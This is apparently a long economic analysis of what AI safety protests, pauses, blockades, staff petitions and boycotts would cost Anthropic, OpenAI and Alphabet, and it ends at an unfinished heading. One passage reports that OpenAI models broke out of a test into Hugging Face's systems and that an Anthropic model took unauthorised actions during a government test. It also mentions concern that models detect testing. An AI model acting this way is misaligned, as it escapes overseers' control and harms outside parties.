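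Anthropic's contracts also give it some flexibility. About $213.8 billion of the total is subject to termination rights that Anthropic can use or to conditions that the parties have yet to meet. Either side can end the SpaceX agreement on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals. If a boycott reduced demand now, Anthropic could drop the expensive capacity first, and profit would fall less than sales. This flexibility should shrink as long-term contracts replace short-term ones, so Anthropic will probably be more exposed to a fall in demand in 2028 than it is today.

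Anthropic's available funds protect it in the meantime. Even with no revenue, $146.6 billion would cover operating expenses at the third-quarter level for about two years, not counting the proceeds of the listing. No plausible boycott would remove all of a company's revenue. The estimate is also slightly too short, because $2 billion of the quarter's expenses were non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. However, lenders can attach conditions to a credit line, and expenses are rising quickly.

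OpenAI looks more exposed. It spends about two dollars for every dollar of revenue. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reports that it had raised $15 billion in its current funding round by 12 November. That would cover about four months of operating losses at the third-quarter rate, though OpenAI presumably has other cash and part of the loss is probably not a cash cost. Still, OpenAI has to keep persuading investors to put in more money, so their confidence is a more promising target for protesters than its sales. But that confidence has survived a worse setback than any protest has yet caused. Some investors bought in at a valuation of $1.25 trillion weeks after OpenAI reported a run rate $20 billion lower than they had heard in September.

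Alphabet is in the strongest position, with operating profit of $40.6 billion in the quarter, most of it from businesses that AI safety protesters do not target. Yet it too is spending more cash than it brings in. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative $9.1 billion. Alphabet expects capital spending of about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. The analyst Luke Lango said in the article that Alphabet was building "with shareholders’ money instead of its own cash". Unlike OpenAI, though, Alphabet could stop needing outside money by building fewer data centres.

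The companies also have financial ties to one another. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, equal to more than a fifth of Alphabet's $567.7 billion backlog of contracted revenue, and Alphabet owns shares in both Anthropic and SpaceX. A campaign that seriously damaged Anthropic would therefore hurt its suppliers too. That could multiply the harm, but it also gives some very rich companies a reason to help Anthropic through a bad year by letting it pay later or buying more of its shares.

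## What slowing development would cost a developer

Anthropic could meet the mildest demands of AI safety campaigners for less than its average daily revenue. A three-month halt to its growth could cost it $4 billion to $62 billion in sales over a year. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how fast the company would otherwise have grown.

### The demands in order of cost

The table below ranks six demands by their rough cost to Anthropic, which has published the most detailed figures. For the two pauses, the cost is the sales lost over four quarters.

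| Demand | What the company gives up | Rough cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Staff time, and some freedom to change plans quietly | Almost nothing |
| Admit outside evaluators | Some secrecy, and control over what critics publish | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Delay one release by a month | A month of extra sales from the new model | $0.3bn to $0.8bn |
| Pause for three months together with rivals | A quarter's growth | $4bn to $62bn |
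| Pause for three months alone | A quarter's growth, and customers who leave | $12bn to $75bn, if a tenth of its business leaves |
| Stop for good | All future models | Much of its $1.75tn market value |

A leading developer gives up very little today by agreeing to publish a safety framework, which is a company's account of which AI capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do about them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve developers with such a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* from GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance.

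A company that admits outside evaluators gives up more secrecy than money. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), external reviewers of the company's risk reports see everything except what Anthropic removes for legal reasons, and they may publish their criticisms. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus as also accepting embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. If this occupied 50 staff at $1 million each, it would cost about six and a half hours of revenue a year. The larger risk for the company is that an evaluator finds something that delays a release.

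Delaying one release costs a developer fairly little if the next one arrives on time. Semafor reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed that developers share new models with a standards body 30 days before launch. If Anthropic's growth stopped for a month and then caught up completely, the company would lose one month's growth in sales, which is $0.3 billion if sales are growing at 15% a quarter and $0.8 billion at 47%. If every later release also slipped by a month, the loss over a year could reach $21 billion.

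Pacing does not have a fixed place in the ranking, because it can be mild or severe. Suppose it cut Anthropic's growth from 47% a quarter to 30% for a year. Lost sales would be about $57 billion, nearly as much as from a three-month halt at the faster rate. (How closely sales follow the pace of model improvement is anyone's guess, so this is only an illustration.)

The cost of permanently stopping development depends on what happens to existing models. A company that stopped training but kept selling its existing models could survive until its customers found something better. Stop AI also wants existing models destroyed, which would leave Anthropic's shareholders with a company that had some cash but could not pay most of what it has promised its suppliers. The suppliers would therefore bear part of the loss.

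### How much a delay costs in sales

In a simple model, a pause delays the company's revenue growth by the length of the pause. If revenue is *R* this quarter and would grow by a fraction *g* every quarter, then without a delay the company takes in R(1+g) next quarter, R(1+g)² the quarter after, and R(1+g)^N in quarter *N*. With a delay of one quarter, it takes in *R* next quarter, R(1+g) the quarter after, and R(1+g)^(N−1) in quarter *N*.

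Most of the terms appear in both lists and cancel when one subtracts the second from the first. Only the last term of the first list and the first term of the second remain, so the loss is

**R(1+g)^N − R = R × ((1+g)^N − 1)**

If Anthropic's revenue kept growing 47% a quarter for four quarters from its third-quarter level of $16.96 billion, a one-quarter delay would cost it about $62 billion in revenue (16.96 × (1.47⁴ − 1)). At 15% growth a quarter, the delay would cost about $13 billion.

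The intermediate quarters cancel out even if the growth rate changes from quarter to quarter, so a one-quarter delay always costs the last counted quarter's revenue minus the current quarter's. This makes the estimate very sensitive to how long fast growth lasts. At 47% growth, counting eight quarters instead of four raises the cost to about $350 billion. But Anthropic would then be taking in nearly three times as much as Alphabet does now, which seems very unlikely.

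Growth could also fade quickly. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes two paths for the next four quarters. Revenue would total $193.6 billion if growth holds its third-quarter pace and $81.7 billion if it keeps slowing. The lower total matches a growth rate that falls by about two-thirds each quarter, as it did between the second quarter and the third. On that path, revenue would level off near $21 billion a quarter, and a one-quarter delay would cost only $4 billion.

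A longer pause costs more, though not in strict proportion to its length. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a whole year, Anthropic's sales would be about $126 billion lower than on the fast path, $30 billion lower than with 15% growth and $14 billion lower than on the fading path.

For OpenAI, with revenue of $10 billion and growth of nearly 50% in the latest quarter, the formula estimates the cost of a three-month delay at about $40 billion, or $7.5 billion if growth were 15%. The formula is of little use for Google DeepMind because Alphabet does not report the lab's revenue separately.

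### From lost sales to lost profit

A company that loses a dollar of sales also avoids some costs, so it loses less than a dollar of profit. The difference depends on which costs fall.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the second. That margin excludes stock-based pay and the cost of matching employees' donations. Multiplying lost sales by 15% assumes that every cost in the adjusted accounts, including research and salaries, is delayed by a quarter along with the revenue.

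A developer could not cut all its costs during a short pause, because staff would stay on the payroll and many computing contracts would keep running. The cost of serving customers is the most certain to fall. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on this in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If only that cost fell, each dollar of lost sales would reduce Anthropic's profit by about 85 cents.

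| Growth over the next year | Lost sales | Lost profit at a 15% margin | Lost profit at an 85% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% every quarter | $62bn | $9.2bn | $53bn |
| 15% every quarter | $13bn | $1.9bn | $11bn |
| 15% at first, fading to almost nothing | $4bn | $0.6bn | $3.4bn |

The method does not work for OpenAI, which spends about two dollars for every dollar it takes in. Multiplying its lost sales by a negative margin would imply that a pause makes money. It might for a few months, if OpenAI could cut its training bills quickly, but investors fund its losses because they expect better models later.

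### What the formula leaves out

Under the formula, all growth stops during the delay. In practice, companies would keep finding new uses for the models they already have. If only a share *s* of growth in the delayed quarter depends on new models, the loss is *s* times the formula's result. If growth is 30% a quarter and half of it would continue without new models, Anthropic would lose about $16 billion in sales and, at the 85% margin, $13 billion in profit. That is probably a better central guess than any in the table, although the growth rate and the share are both assumptions.

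A pause would also free up computing capacity. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026. It would still have to pay for some of this, but it could use some of the capacity to serve customers and buy less short-term compute, which is expensive. The saving would be smaller if, as Irving suggests, the company moved its researchers to safety and product work, because that work also needs computing power.

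Slowing development would cost a developer more if customers left for a rival. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from business customers who pay for what they use, and Kahn reports that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than the company sells in three months.

If a three-month pause permanently drove away customers who account for 10% of sales, the further loss over a year would be about $13 billion on the fast path, $8.5 billion at 15% growth and $8 billion on the fading path. On the fading path, losing those customers would cost twice as much as the delay itself, because a company loses less by waiting once its market has stopped growing quickly, but still can't easily replace customers.

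Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter, but still rose by 47%. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to rivals', and notes that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. The continued growth suggests that customers do not all leave within weeks when a developer falls behind. But Anthropic was still releasing models, and customers might react differently to a company that had announced it would stop.

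Share value gives another way to estimate the cost. If investors want a return of 10% a year and a pause delays all of Anthropic's future profits by three months, those profits would be worth about 2.4% less today. On a market value of $1.75 trillion, that is a loss of $41 billion, and the estimate requires no assumption about growth over the next four quarters. A year's pause would reduce the value by about 9%, or $159 billion. These figures measure the same lost profits as the earlier estimates, so adding them together would count the loss twice.

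A fall in share value might also matter less to Anthropic's managers than to those at most companies. According to Anthropic's registration statement, its legal form obliges it to balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit, the responsible development of AI. The co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. If Anthropic paused development, outside shareholders could sell their shares, but they could not easily replace the people who made the decision. Managers may find it harder to ignore staff who are paid partly in shares.

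### Bills that continue during a pause

A developer can have to keep paying for computing long after it decides to pause, as Anthropic's contract with SpaceX illustrates. The price was $1.25 billion a month in May 2026, and the companies have since enlarged the deal. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the price will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December.

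Both agreements still allow Anthropic to leave on 90 days' notice, but it cannot give notice until January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other. If it decided to pause in early December and gave notice as soon as it could, it would leave the first agreement in early April and the second at the end of May. By then it would have paid SpaceX roughly $12 billion to $19 billion, depending on how the monthly fee is divided between the two agreements. After March, the three-month notice period would cost at least about $9 billion.

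Anthropic already seems to be paying well above the May rate. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the unnamed customer behind 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. That would be about $5 billion, or two-thirds rather than half of the revenue of SpaceX's AI business.

Leaving the contract could also help Anthropic's rivals. SpaceX told US regulators that it could easily move the capacity to other customers, because frontier computing is scarce, or use it for its own models. If Anthropic paused alone, another developer might train its next model on the chips Anthropic had given up.

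Other contracts run longer. Anthropic's payments to suppliers over the coming year slightly exceed a year of revenue at the third-quarter level, so without growth, its revenue would not cover those payments, even before salaries. It has enough cash to get through one such year, but probably not several.

### How the developers judge a pause alone

Anthropic once committed to pausing, even alone, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The commitment was in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. According to the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when progress outpaces safety procedures.

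Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

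Anthropic's policy still promises a delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Anthropic would lose relatively little by delaying in either situation, because it is either comfortably ahead or facing rivals who have accepted similar burdens. The policy no longer requires a delay when a reckless rival is close behind, which is when Anthropic would lose more by delaying.

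Anthropic can still choose to pause in that case, and in April it amended the policy to make clear that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). But campaigners can no longer demand that Anthropic keep a promise, as they could before February, and now have to persuade it to make one.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", meaning that its AI systems do the work of improving their successors. If this is right, the delay formula understates how much a developer would lose by pausing alone, because a rival whose AI speeds up its research would make more than three months' worth of progress in three months. Some speedup has already happened. According to Anthropic figures reported by Quartz, Claude accounts for more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase,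 and the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier.

These statements may exaggerate the harm of slowing down, because a company has good reason to tell campaigners that a concession would be ruinous and must warn investors in its prospectus about almost everything that might go wrong. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to look like a normal company. But the February policy is better evidence than the prospectus, since Anthropic accepted public criticism for giving up a promise that had been part of its reputation.

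Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise states that some safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Google can also consider rivals' products when it judges whether a model is safe to release, reasoning that its own release probably adds little risk if equally capable models with few safeguards are already available. Hassabis wants a US watchdog that could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers mount, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

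OpenAI's view of a unilateral slowdown is less clear. *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, by Peers, reports that Sam Altman praised Hassabis's proposal, but the proposal is for joint action, so his praise does not show what he would do without a joint plan.

### Why pausing together costs less

In a coordinated slowdown, each company still loses a quarter's growth and keeps paying for computing, but its customers have no better model to switch to. If Anthropic would have lost a tenth of its business by pausing alone, keeping that business is worth about $8 billion to $13 billion over a year. The saving could be far larger if Anthropic would have lost its place at the frontier by pausing alone.

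If nobody were releasing better models, companies might feel less pressure to cut prices, or they might cut them more because they would have little else to compete on.

A coordinated pause also gives each developer a reason to cheat, because one that secretly continued while the others stopped could take the lead. Anthropic said in June 2026 that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". It wants any pause to include well-funded developers in several countries, each able to check that the others have stopped. A developer outside the agreement could take customers from everyone inside it, so how much developers save by coordinating depends on who joins.

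Requests for developers to pause without an agreement among them have a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months and gathered tens of thousands of signatures. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no developer paused, and he thinks none of them could be confident that the others would follow.

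### The obstacle in US competition law

An agreement between developers that reduced the losses from a pause might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits for competition against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds without this weighing, such as agreements to limit output. A coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

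Felstead, who studies competition law and AI, doubts that safety would be a good defence even if a court weighed benefits against harms. He cites a case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product, but a company's lawyers would have to advise it without knowing whether a court would do so.

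The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal agreement to stop is the riskiest. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

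For a pause to hold, companies would need firm commitments, a duty to notify one another, inspections and some penalty for cheating. Those terms would also help to prove an illegal agreement. A vague understanding would carry less legal risk, but companies could break it more easily.

The risk of antitrust suits adds to what a joint pause would cost developers. Companies that lose an antitrust case can owe three times the damage they caused, so a pause that cost customers $1 billion could lead to $3 billion in damages, on top of years of litigation. Even if the federal government supported the pause and declined to sue, state attorneys general and customers still could.

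It is harder to say how a court would treat Stop the AI Race's demand that each chief executive promise to pause if all the others do. Making each promise as a separate public statement seems low-risk, but matching promises that depend on one another start to look like an agreement, especially once the companies begin checking on one another.

Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, could publish guidance on when they would weigh the benefits of a safety pause. This guidance would help, but it would not bind private plaintiffs. A law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability would remove most of the antitrust risk, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. PauseAI prefers a treaty that governments enforce, which would have the same effect if Congress wrote it into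 US law.

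## Office blockades and pressure on staff

Blocking Anthropic's lobby for half a day probably costs the company between $50,000 and $4 million, or about half an hour of revenue at most. Staff who leave or refuse to work can cost it much more, since losing one researcher may cost over $1 million and losing a whole team could delay a model. So far, though, there is little evidence that protesters outside the building change employees' minds.

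### Half a day at the door

Most AI safety protests do not stop anyone from working. PauseAI US said in a November 2025 statement that it plans its protests with the authorities and building security, and assigns a volunteer to keep the pavement clear. Almost all disruption to work therefore comes from Stop AI and the people who join its blockades.

The value of the work a company loses in a blockade is roughly

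**staff due in the building × share who cannot work elsewhere × hours × cost per hour**

and the company may also have to pay for extra guards and lawyers. Anthropic has disclosed enough to give a rough cost per hour. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives about 5,300 employees on 30 September and personnel expenses of $3.152 billion for the first half of the year. That works out at nearly $600,000 per person for six months, or about $600 an hour. (The real figure was probably higher, because Anthropic is likely to have had fewer employees in the spring.) The low case uses a base salary of $400,000, or $200 an hour, since Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic pays base salaries of "$400K+".

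| | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff due in the building | 1,000 | 3,000 | Assumed, out of about 5,300 in all |
| Share who cannot work elsewhere | 5% | 50% | Assumed |
| Hours lost | 4 | 4 | Half a day |
| Cost per hour | $200 | $600 | Base salary; personnel expenses |
| **Lost work** | **$40,000** | **$3.6m** | |
| Extra guards | $5,000 | $50,000 | Assumed |
| Legal fees | $5,000 | $350,000 | Assumed |
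| **Total** | **$50,000** | **$4m** | |

The number of people left with nothing to do is 50 in the low case and 1,500 in the high case, which accounts for most of the gap between the totals. The blockade of 19 November was probably nearer the low case. It began around noon, when most people coming in that day would already have been at their desks, and lasted two and a half hours at most. Even if all 5,300 employees had stopped work for four hours, the cost at $600 an hour each would have been under $13 million, or about 100 minutes of revenue.

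A blockade costs Anthropic little because it hardly affects what the company sells. Unlike a lunch counter, Anthropic makes no money from the space that protesters occupy. Its models run in distant data centres, and customers can keep using them during a blockade. Cape Fear Advisors list some of these sites, including two clusters of SpaceX data centres and a campus in Kentucky that a supplier will deliver in 2027 and 2028. Training runs in data centres already continue overnight and at weekends. An engineer who cannot reach her desk can work on a laptop elsewhere, though people who look after equipment or work in secure rooms may have to wait.

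The public also pays for some of the security. After the arrests, Pho saw police officers form a wall around the front door while Stop AI's supporters kept pacing around the building. Without the police, Anthropic would have needed more guards of its own.

Blockades should become cheaper for the company if they continue. Within days, managers would tell staff to work from home or find them another way in, and the cost would fall towards the low case. Blockades on 250 working days a year would cost $12.5 million in the low case and $1 billion in the high case, slightly more than the top estimate for releasing one model a month late.

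### Lockdowns and bodyguards

The best-documented lockdown of an AI company's offices followed a reported threat of violence. WIRED reported that on 21 November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside because it believed a former member of Stop AI wanted to hurt them. The company circulated pictures of him, told staff to remove their badges when they left, and advised them not to wear clothes with the OpenAI logo. Callers told police that he had threatened to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people", according to Fortune (2026). Stop AI said that it had expelled the man, one of its co-founders, after he assaulted another member, and that it had warned the police and the major developers' security teams.

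OpenAI's staff could keep working during the lockdown, though perhaps less productively. If 1,000 of them each lost two hours of work, the cost was $1.2 million at the $600 an hour used for Anthropic. A single threat may therefore cost more than most blockades, but Stop AI and PauseAI US both condemned this one, and neither would want to repeat it.

Anthropic's share prospectus shows that in 2025 the company spent $2.75 million on guarding Dario Amodei, $1.29 million on guarding his sister Daniela, the company's president, and about $97,000 on private flights that his security programme required (Lin, 2026, *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*). The total of $4.1 million equals a little over half an hour of revenue at the latest rate. It covers only the two executives, not office guards.

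Protest probably explains only a small part of this spending, since wealthy and famous executives need guarding anyway. The prospectus cites security studies, media attention and "bona fide business-related" concerns. Of the threats Lin describes, one came from a customer who wanted a refund and another from a job applicant who accused Anthropic of stealing his work. Meta spent about $25 million on Mark Zuckerberg's security and private flights in the same year, although AI safety groups mostly protest elsewhere.

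The bill for 2026 may be much higher. Liferaft, a security intelligence firm, counted seven times as many online threats against AI executives and data centres in May as in late February. (Liferaft sells to worried companies, so it has a reason to stress the danger.)

### What it costs to lose a researcher

In 2019 Demis Hassabis advised AI researchers who disagreed with a company to "vote with their feet", because "there aren't enough researchers to go around". Belfield opens *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) with this advice and explains why it might work. He argues that bargaining power depends on how well each side can harm the other and withstand harm itself. AI companies rely on highly skilled people who are hard to replace, and their products need constant maintenance, so a company cannot operate for long with only a few staff. But few technology workers belong to a union, and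 many have signed non-disclosure agreements, which can keep them quiet even after they leave.

When an employee leaves, the company loses roughly the value of their work, minus the pay it saves, for as long as the post stays empty. Anthropic spends about $1.2 million a year on the average employee. If a researcher's work is worth three times that and it takes six months to find someone as good, the company loses (3 × $1.2 million − $1.2 million) × 0.5, or $1.2 million, before recruitment costs. That is about the cost of 24 low-case blockades, or a third of the cost of a high-case one. The multiple of three is a guess, but revenue per employee is more than five times the average cost of employing someone.

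A campaign that wanted to raise the cost of disruption would gain much more by persuading one team to leave than by persuading the same number of people at random. Losing ten people from across the company would cost Anthropic perhaps $12 million. If the ten were instead the only people who understood how to train the next model, and their departure delayed it by a month, Anthropic could lose $300 million to $800 million in sales.

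Staff may also be losing some of this power. Belfield expected the supply of trained researchers to grow, and thought this might weaken their position if demand did not keep up. By 2026 staff were also competing with AI models, and Claude was writing most of the code added at Anthropic. If fifty people with AI can do the work of five hundred, a company can survive losing many more employees, although the few who understand the whole system would be even harder to replace.

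### Project Maven

The best-known case of technology workers winning a concession from their employer is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google's involvement became public in March 2018. Belfield writes that in April, 3,000 employees signed an open letter opposing it. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles.

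Google gave up very little money. According to press reports at the time, managers told staff the contract was worth $9 million, while leaked emails put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months. The larger figure was about one hour of Alphabet's 2018 revenue.

Belfield cites pay of $300,000 to $500,000 around that time for AI specialists with little experience. Assuming pay of $400,000, the method used above for Anthropic puts the cost of each departure at $400,000 too. If 38 of the 3,000 signatories, about one in eighty, had resigned, Google would have lost more than the whole contract was worth. Conceding was therefore cheaper even if managers thought only that many were serious about leaving.

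Google probably conceded more than one contract. According to the leaked emails, the work might grow to $250 million a year, and in October 2018 Google also withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a big Pentagon cloud computing contract. But even $250 million is a sixteenth of the lowest estimate of what Anthropic would lose by pausing for three months together with its rivals.

Other campaigns at Google in 2018 also sought changes that would not affect its main business. In November, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment. The walkout contributed to the end of forced arbitration, which had kept such complaints out of court, for full-time workers. When staff learned of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, they wrote another open letter. Two of them called fighting one project at a time "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

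In 2026 Google was again reportedly negotiating over military AI, as was OpenAI, after Anthropic had turned down the government's terms. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that staff from both companies asked for limits. They accused the government of playing the companies off against each other, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Staff who organise across companies can answer the main objection to a unilateral slowdown, because managers who give way have less to fear from rivals whose own staff are demanding the same thing.

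### The 2026 petition

A much larger group of staff organised across companies in July 2026, and their managers joined them. A copy of the list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier*, made on its release day, has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total passed 1,200 the next day. Anthropic's signatories included Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders, and equalled about a tenth of the workforce the company reported two months later.

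The petition put little pressure on the companies. It asked the US government to act, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that it did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed it, and Axios reported him as saying that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

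Even so, nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories (267 of 1,134) stayed anonymous. Some may dislike publicity, but others apparently saw a risk in signing by name even though their own leaders supported the demand. A petition asking the company to stop training would probably attract fewer signatories, with a larger share of them anonymous.

If Anthropic's 533 signatories refused to work for a week, the company would lose about $13 million worth of work at $600 an hour, equal to about 100 minutes of revenue. As with resignations, the serious losses would come later, if the strike delayed a release.

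Some people in the industry credit the petition with a real slowdown. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic then said it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator who signed the petition as an OpenAI employee, asked in a post whether the pauses were a "Pacing the frontier success story" and hoped that next time the companies would act before an accident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

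The accidents explain the pauses better than the petition does. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and one of Anthropic's had taken unauthorised actions during a British government test. These accidents prompted both the petition and the pauses, so the pauses might well have happened without the petition. The petition may have made it easier for managers to pause, since they knew many of their staff would approve.

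### Resignations and share awards

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after only four months there and about six weeks after signing the petition. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. His post announcing his resignation had more than 115 million views within days. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He also worried that models can now detect when someone is testing them.

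Mrinank Sharma, a more senior colleague of Coxon's, had left Anthropic in February. He had led its Safeguards Research Team since it started in early 2025. According to Landymore's *Doom and Gloom*, his farewell letter warned of a world "in peril" but gave few specifics. Sharma was probably harder to replace than Coxon, since he had been at the company since 2023 and ran a team. Coxon's departure probably mattered more for the attention it drew.

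Belfield cites a small 2019 British survey in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. If 16% of Anthropic's staff did the same, about 850 people would leave, at a cost of around $1 billion. But the survey covered whole careers, in a different country and when there was much less money in AI, so it is weak evidence of how many people would resign in any one year.

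Share awards make it expensive for staff to quit before they receive the shares. Someone who expects to receive $2 million in shares over the next two years gives up that money by quitting now. Coxon accepted such a loss, but Axios notes that researchers who had resigned from Google and elsewhere did so after years of work, and presumably after receiving their shares. Fortune reports that Amodei is concerned about how such large financial incentives affect his company's ability to keep people who are committed to its mission.

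A public listing gives employees a strong reason to stay while they wait for more shares or for permission to sell the ones they have. Once they can sell, some will be rich enough to resign on principle. Departures from Anthropic over safety might therefore rise in 2027, and observers could easily mistake this effect of the listing for the effect of a protest.

Staff who own shares could also lose money if the company agreed to protesters' demands. Google's employees lost nothing when it dropped Project Maven. If a year's pause reduced Anthropic's value by 9%, as estimated earlier, an employee with $5 million in shares would lose $450,000. A three-month pause would cost the same person about $120,000. Some would accept that loss for a lower chance of catastrophe, but it is much harder to ask this of staff than to ask them to sign a letter about a contract in which they have no personal stake.

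### Does protest outside move people inside?

The timing gives protesters some reason to claim influence. They had stood outside the developers' offices for years before the petition, and some had gone on hunger strike there. According to Axios, sceptics, academics and opponents of data centres used to lead the slowdown campaign, but company founders and chief scientists increasingly champion it.

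But insiders have mostly given other reasons for changing their minds. Accounts of the petition mention the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's own research on AI systems that improve themselves, while Coxon talked about racing and testing. According to KQED, the AI researcher David Krueger spoke at the protest outside Anthropic on 19 November, so he had an obvious reason to credit protest. Yet when Nolan asked him about the petition in July, he guessed that many signatories just had "a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to". Protest could be one of those things, since people are often poor judges of what influenced them, and a researcher may not like to admit that it was a protester.

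Comparing companies also does little to show whether protests influence staff. Anthropic supplied 47% of the first day's signatories, and protesters have often targeted its offices. But it also recruits people who worry about AI, and its chief executive signed, so its share would probably have been high without the protests. A survey of staff before and after a series of protests would be far more informative, especially if it included an office that no one had picketed.

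Protest might also make staff defensive. People who feel accused of endangering the world may grow closer to colleagues who feel accused too, and stop listening, especially if they are afraid. After the OpenAI lockdown, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Stop AI had ended its statement with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win" on a day when hundreds of employees were anxious about their safety. An employee whose company has just told her to hide her badge is unlikely to talk to even a peaceful protester with a Stop AI sign. PauseAI US seems to recognise the problem, since it checks signs beforehand and turns away any with words or images that could suggest violence.

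Coxon, the clearest link between staff and protesters, had already resigned two months before joining the crowd outside Anthropic. Protest groups offer company and an audience, which may be more useful to people who already want to leave than to people who have never considered it. Belfield suggests that offers of legal or financial support could help staff speak out despite their non-disclosure agreements. Protest groups might be able to afford legal advice for a few people, but not to replace their pay. The $1 million a year that PauseAI wanted for its expansion would cover two and a half base salaries at $400,000, with nothing left to replace the shares that staff also receive.

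## Customer boycotts and investor reactions

If a million people cancelled $20-a-month ChatGPT subscriptions for a year, OpenAI would lose at most $240 million, or 0.6% of its annual revenue at the latest quarterly rate. QuitGPT, the best-known boycott of an AI company, may have cost OpenAI less than that, and many of the people who left seem to have switched to Anthropic. Protest can also lower a company's market value by billions of dollars, but the company does not have to pay that money to anyone.

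### How QuitGPT began

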